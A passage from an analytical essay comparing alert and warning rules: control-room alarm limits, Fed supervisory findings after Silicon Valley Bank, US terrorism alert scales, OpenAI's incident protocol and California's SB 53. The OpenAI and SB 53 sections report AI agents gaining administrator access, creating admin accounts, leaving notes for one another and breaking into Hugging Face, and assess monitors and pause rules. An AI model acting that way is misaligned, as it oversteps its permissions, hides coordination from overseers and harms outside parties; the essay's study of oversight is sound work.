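In their article, two people involved in the research describe the official limits as conservative. But the operators in the simulator had almost nothing to do except answer alarms. Operators in a real plant also adjust equipment, keep records and talk to colleagues, and the limits do not specify how much of this other work they allow for. The experiments measured response times and accuracy, so a plant cannot use the results to estimate how many accidents a lower alarm rate would prevent.

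Many plants have found the limits hard to meet. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes. No console stayed within the upset limit throughout, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Companies tended to submit data from their better-performing consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

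Reducing the number of alarms does not always help. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues cite a study of a system that suppressed 80 percent of alarms. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. An alarm that needs no action may still help an operator follow what the plant is doing.

Stanton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 45 people picked out target messages from a scrolling list while doing a second task. They did worse when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. Changing the share of targets among the messages between 2, 6 and 10 percent made no detectable difference. This result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that false alarms weaken responses, because participants had to classify every message and so could not start ignoring the list,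 as a reader who has lost trust in it might. With only five people in each of nine groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

The evidence for the 80/15/5 split is weaker. The students in the first simulator study got equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while the professionals got the recommended mix. Grouping alarms by priority helped the students significantly but not the professionals. The professionals may have needed less help because they had few high-priority alarms to find, or because they were more experienced. Neither study tested different splits on the same people.

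Plants tend to overuse the top label. In an undergraduate dissertation covering two companies, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard, which would put it at 25 to 30 percent. Engineers assign these labels when they configure the system, so people may exaggerate priority even when they are not competing for a reader's attention in the moment.

The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate the targets. An AI developer could do this with the method used to check the upset limit. If its on-call engineer takes 20 minutes to check an alert and should be busy for at most 80 percent of an eight-hour shift, she can handle about 19 alerts per shift, or about 7 if she also has to spend half the shift writing code.

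### Findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors send warnings to readers who are more like the executive. Federal Reserve examiners report a bank's problems to its board and senior managers. A "matter requiring attention" is a problem the bank has to fix, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is a more urgent one. For the worst problems, supervisors can take enforcement action.

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It failed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. At the time it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a press article copied by News Sniffer. Supervisors had started work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it.

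The bank's board may have lost track of the most important findings because there were 31 of them, or it may have understood them and put off the repairs. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) primarily blamed the board and management for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. Barr (2023), the Fed official who led the review, told senators that both regulation and supervision had weaknesses.

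A shorter list might have helped if the board was distracted, but if it was postponing the repairs, it needed a deadline with a consequence, such as automatic limits on growth until the bank fixed the problem.

At first, supervisors sent more warnings. Barr later said the Fed had issued more findings and enforcement actions and had lowered banks' ratings more often, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors have stepped-up vigilance since SVB*. He attributed the increase to economic conditions and said policy had not changed.

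### The Federal Reserve raises its threshold

The Fed changed direction under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) told examiners in published principles to focus on material financial risks. *Fed issues new principles to significantly shift bank supervisory priorities* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes these principles and a parallel proposal from two other bank regulators as an effort to reduce the number and breadth of formal findings.

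The current *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, April 2026) allows examiners to make a formal finding about a threat to a bank's soundness only if the problem has already done significant harm to the bank's finances, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not fix it in time. Enforcement action on these grounds requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning substantially more than significant.

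Examiners can still raise smaller problems as nonbinding "supervisory observations." The Fed had previously told them to stop using observations, so they had to either issue a formal finding or say nothing. That may have led them to issue formal findings for some minor problems. Restoring observations could therefore make the list of formal findings more useful, even if examiners report just as many problems overall.

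Findings must also be clear enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what would be satisfactory. If a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts fixing it, examiners will normally record only an observation. This gives banks a reason to look for problems and disclose them.

### The case for and against narrowing

Supporters of the new approach argue that examiners had spread their attention too widely. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness compared some bank examination to management consulting and argued that examiners needed to use their existing powers on core risks like those that sank Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's inspector general also criticized supervisors for not tailoring their work to the bank's most important risks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2023). Bowman described the new approach as "sharpening"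 the Fed's focus, not narrowing it.

The new threshold might well have covered the problem that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. Guynn and Williams give two examples of significant harm: a loss that would leave a bank less than well capitalized, counting its assets at either their original cost or their current value, and a rapid, significant outflow of cash. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses on its bonds were about as large as its capital.

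Critics can point to Barr's review, which partly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on an earlier effort to make supervision less demanding, though the evidence for this is disputed. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the review's conclusion that a change in supervisory policy had hindered supervisors by "reducing standards," but calls such findings in the review "nebulous." The inspector general apparently did not count a less assertive culture among the root causes.

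A more practical objection is that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. Guynn and Williams want examiners to find threats as early as possible, but not to give excessive attention to procedures and paperwork that pose no material risk. An examiner who sees a bank using a poor model of interest-rate risk may be unable to show that significant harm is likely until rates rise. She needs enough evidence to make her estimates of the harm's probability and size plausible, and this is hardest when the problem is unfamiliar.

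The threshold also treats probability and harm separately, whereas the escalation rule multiplies them. Suppose one problem has a 30 percent chance of costing a bank $100 million, and another has a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion failure. The expected losses are $30 million and $200 million. If examiners do not consider 1 percent a significant probability, only the first problem qualifies for a finding, even though its expected loss is smaller. Bowman or a delegate can allow exceptions, but someone would first have to bring them the case. The memo does tell examiners to escalate possible material risks that existing tools do not adequately address.

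Examiners are also likely to face pressure mainly to issue fewer findings. Guynn and Williams encourage banks to report supervisors who break the new principles. A bank has good reason to complain about an unjustified finding but little reason to complain about a missed problem. Fortune (2025) reports that federal regulators were loosening bank rules more generally at the time, so examiners may have taken the new principles as a signal to object less.

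The Silicon Valley Bank case supports better follow-up more than it supports fewer findings, because supervisors had found weaknesses but had not forced the bank to correct them. The new principles do little to improve follow-up. Examiners must close a finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and they will usually rely on the bank's own auditors to confirm the fix. If it fails, examiners can issue a new finding or act more forcefully, but neither response is automatic.

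### The color-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-color scale for the risk of terrorism. Green meant low risk, blue guarded, yellow elevated, orange high and red severe. Federal agencies were supposed to take specific precautions at each level, but most of the public learned only that the color had changed.

The scale never went below yellow, so two of its five tiers went unused and yellow came to mean an ordinary day. Lowering it would have saved people little trouble, since they did little in response to yellow, but the official who lowered it would have faced blame if an attack followed. Officials raised the whole country to orange several times without telling people where the danger was or what to do. Like the severity labels on Boston's new prescribing software, the colors gave people little reason to treat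 one tier differently from another.

A government task force reviewed the scale in 2009 and found that the public had little confidence in it. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has two alert levels. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is credible, specific and about to happen.

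Each alert is supposed to summarize the threat, including the places or kinds of target at risk if officials know them, describe what the authorities are doing, and recommend steps for the public, businesses and local governments. These elements largely match SBAR, the format nurses use to phone doctors. Officials sometimes send alerts only to the police or to the businesses at risk, so people who cannot use the warning don't receive it.

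Every alert also has an expiry date. Under the color scale, a warning stayed in force until an official took the risk of lowering it. Now it lapses unless someone extends it, so inaction reduces the number of warnings. This default suits a general alert to the public, but it would be dangerous for the engineer's 3 a.m. page, because the warning would lapse if the executive slept through it.

The stricter format gave officials no way to describe a general danger. In December 2015 the department added "bulletins" for broad trends that did not justify an alert. For much of the next eight years, at least one bulletin was in force. The bulletins contained more information than a color, but a reader who saw each one replaced by another might have seen them as equivalent to the old yellow level.

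### OpenAI's protocol after July 2026

Under the protocol OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the responsible teams must then pause the activity within another 30 minutes unless they prove the alert false.

An hour can still be too long. OpenAI reports that agents obtained administrator access to an internal software service at 20:15 UTC on June 26 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. If the monitor had detected the access immediately and staff had taken the full hour the protocol allows, the pause would have come at 21:15. It would have limited how long the agents could use the accounts, but someone would still have had to find the accounts and remove them. Software that ended the test automatically could act sooner.

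OpenAI is developing severity triggers for attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. For training runs, the company plans thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, or correcting it before the next run.

When the company published the protocol in August, it was still defining these triggers, which the pause rule depends on, and working out who may make decisions such as pausing a test or approving a restart. The rule's main example of a severe alert is "violations of a critical security boundary", but two responders could reasonably disagree about which boundaries are critical.

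OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but a monitor that paged staff fifty times a day would probably have caught the agents too. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many other pages the same settings would have produced in those weeks.

The number of severe alerts also affects whether the pause rule can last. Suppose the monitor sends 30 a month, and staff can prove 20 of them false in time. The company must pause activities for the other ten, even though those alerts may all be false too. Managers with a release date would soon have a reason to classify fewer alerts as severe, and the rule would cover less without anyone formally weakening it. Concern about delays ended the Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop.

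### What California requires directors to see

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report certain concerns anonymously inside the company. These include specific and substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

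The company must also update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. This helps her tell whether a failed warning was investigated or ignored. If managers investigated and rejected her concern, she can decide whether to appeal with better evidence. If she hears nothing, she knows that the company has missed a legal duty.

Quarterly reporting protects against a manager who buries a concern, but it is slow. Suppose an employee had used the channel on May 26, 2026, to report that OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another. Agents began breaking into Hugging Face 46 days later. If the next quarterly report was equally likely to come on any day of the following three months, directors would have had about an even chance of seeing the concern before the break-in began.

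The law also does not require directors to do anything with the reports they receive. If a company receives 60 in a quarter, it can comply by sending all 60 in one long file, and the directors may miss the one that matters. A safety team could reduce that risk by grouping and ranking the reports, provided the directors could still see the originals. The duty covers only reports from the anonymous channel, so an ordinary alert like the one on June 27 could still reach only the on-call staff.

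### Tested rules and adopted rules

The table compares the rules by the five features and the evidence for each.

| Rule | Cap on number | Severity tiers | Who must decide | Deadline | Default action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room limits | About 1 per 10 minutes normally, 10 at most | Three | Console operator | None in the limits | None in the limits | Simulator tests of speed and accuracy |
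| Federal Reserve, 2026 | None, but a higher threshold | Observations, two kinds of finding, enforcement | The bank's board and managers | "Timely" repair | None | Adopted without a published test |
| Color-coded scale | None | Five | Unclear for the public | None | The color stays | Nine years of use, then abandoned |
| National Terrorism Advisory System | None | Two, plus bulletins | Whoever receives the alert | Expiry date | The alert lapses | Adopted without a controlled test |
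| OpenAI's protocol | None | Severe alerts and others, with more in development | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert | Pause | The company's estimate for one past incident |
| SB 53 | None | None | Officers and directors receive reports but need not decide | Quarterly | None | Adopted; too recent to judge |

Of these rules, only the control-room limits cap the number of warnings, and researchers have tested only those limits in experiments. This may be because control-room alarms are frequent enough to count and simulate. A bank's board or an AI company's directors get too few warnings for researchers to measure how many they can handle in a short experiment.

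Officials had reasons to abandon the color scale, but they never compared regions with and without it. The public's lack of confidence in the scale shows that it informed people poorly, but not how many precautions the alerts prompted among the police and other agencies, which had clearer instructions than the public did.

The Federal Reserve could test its new threshold on old cases. It could take the findings from Silicon Valley Bank and from similar banks that survived, remove the names and dates, and ask examiners which findings meet the threshold. If most of the findings about Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and deposits qualified and most of the others did not, the case for narrowing would be much stronger. Some examiners would recognize the bank, so the Fed would also need to include less famous failures.

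OpenAI can test its protocol more directly by planting harmless copies of the June and July behavior in real test environments, at different hours and without telling the on-call staff. It could then record whether the monitor detected the behavior, how long staff took to find the right test, and whether they paused it when they could not explain the alert. A few drills a month would show whether someone can carry out the protocol at three in the morning, though not how well it prevents disasters.
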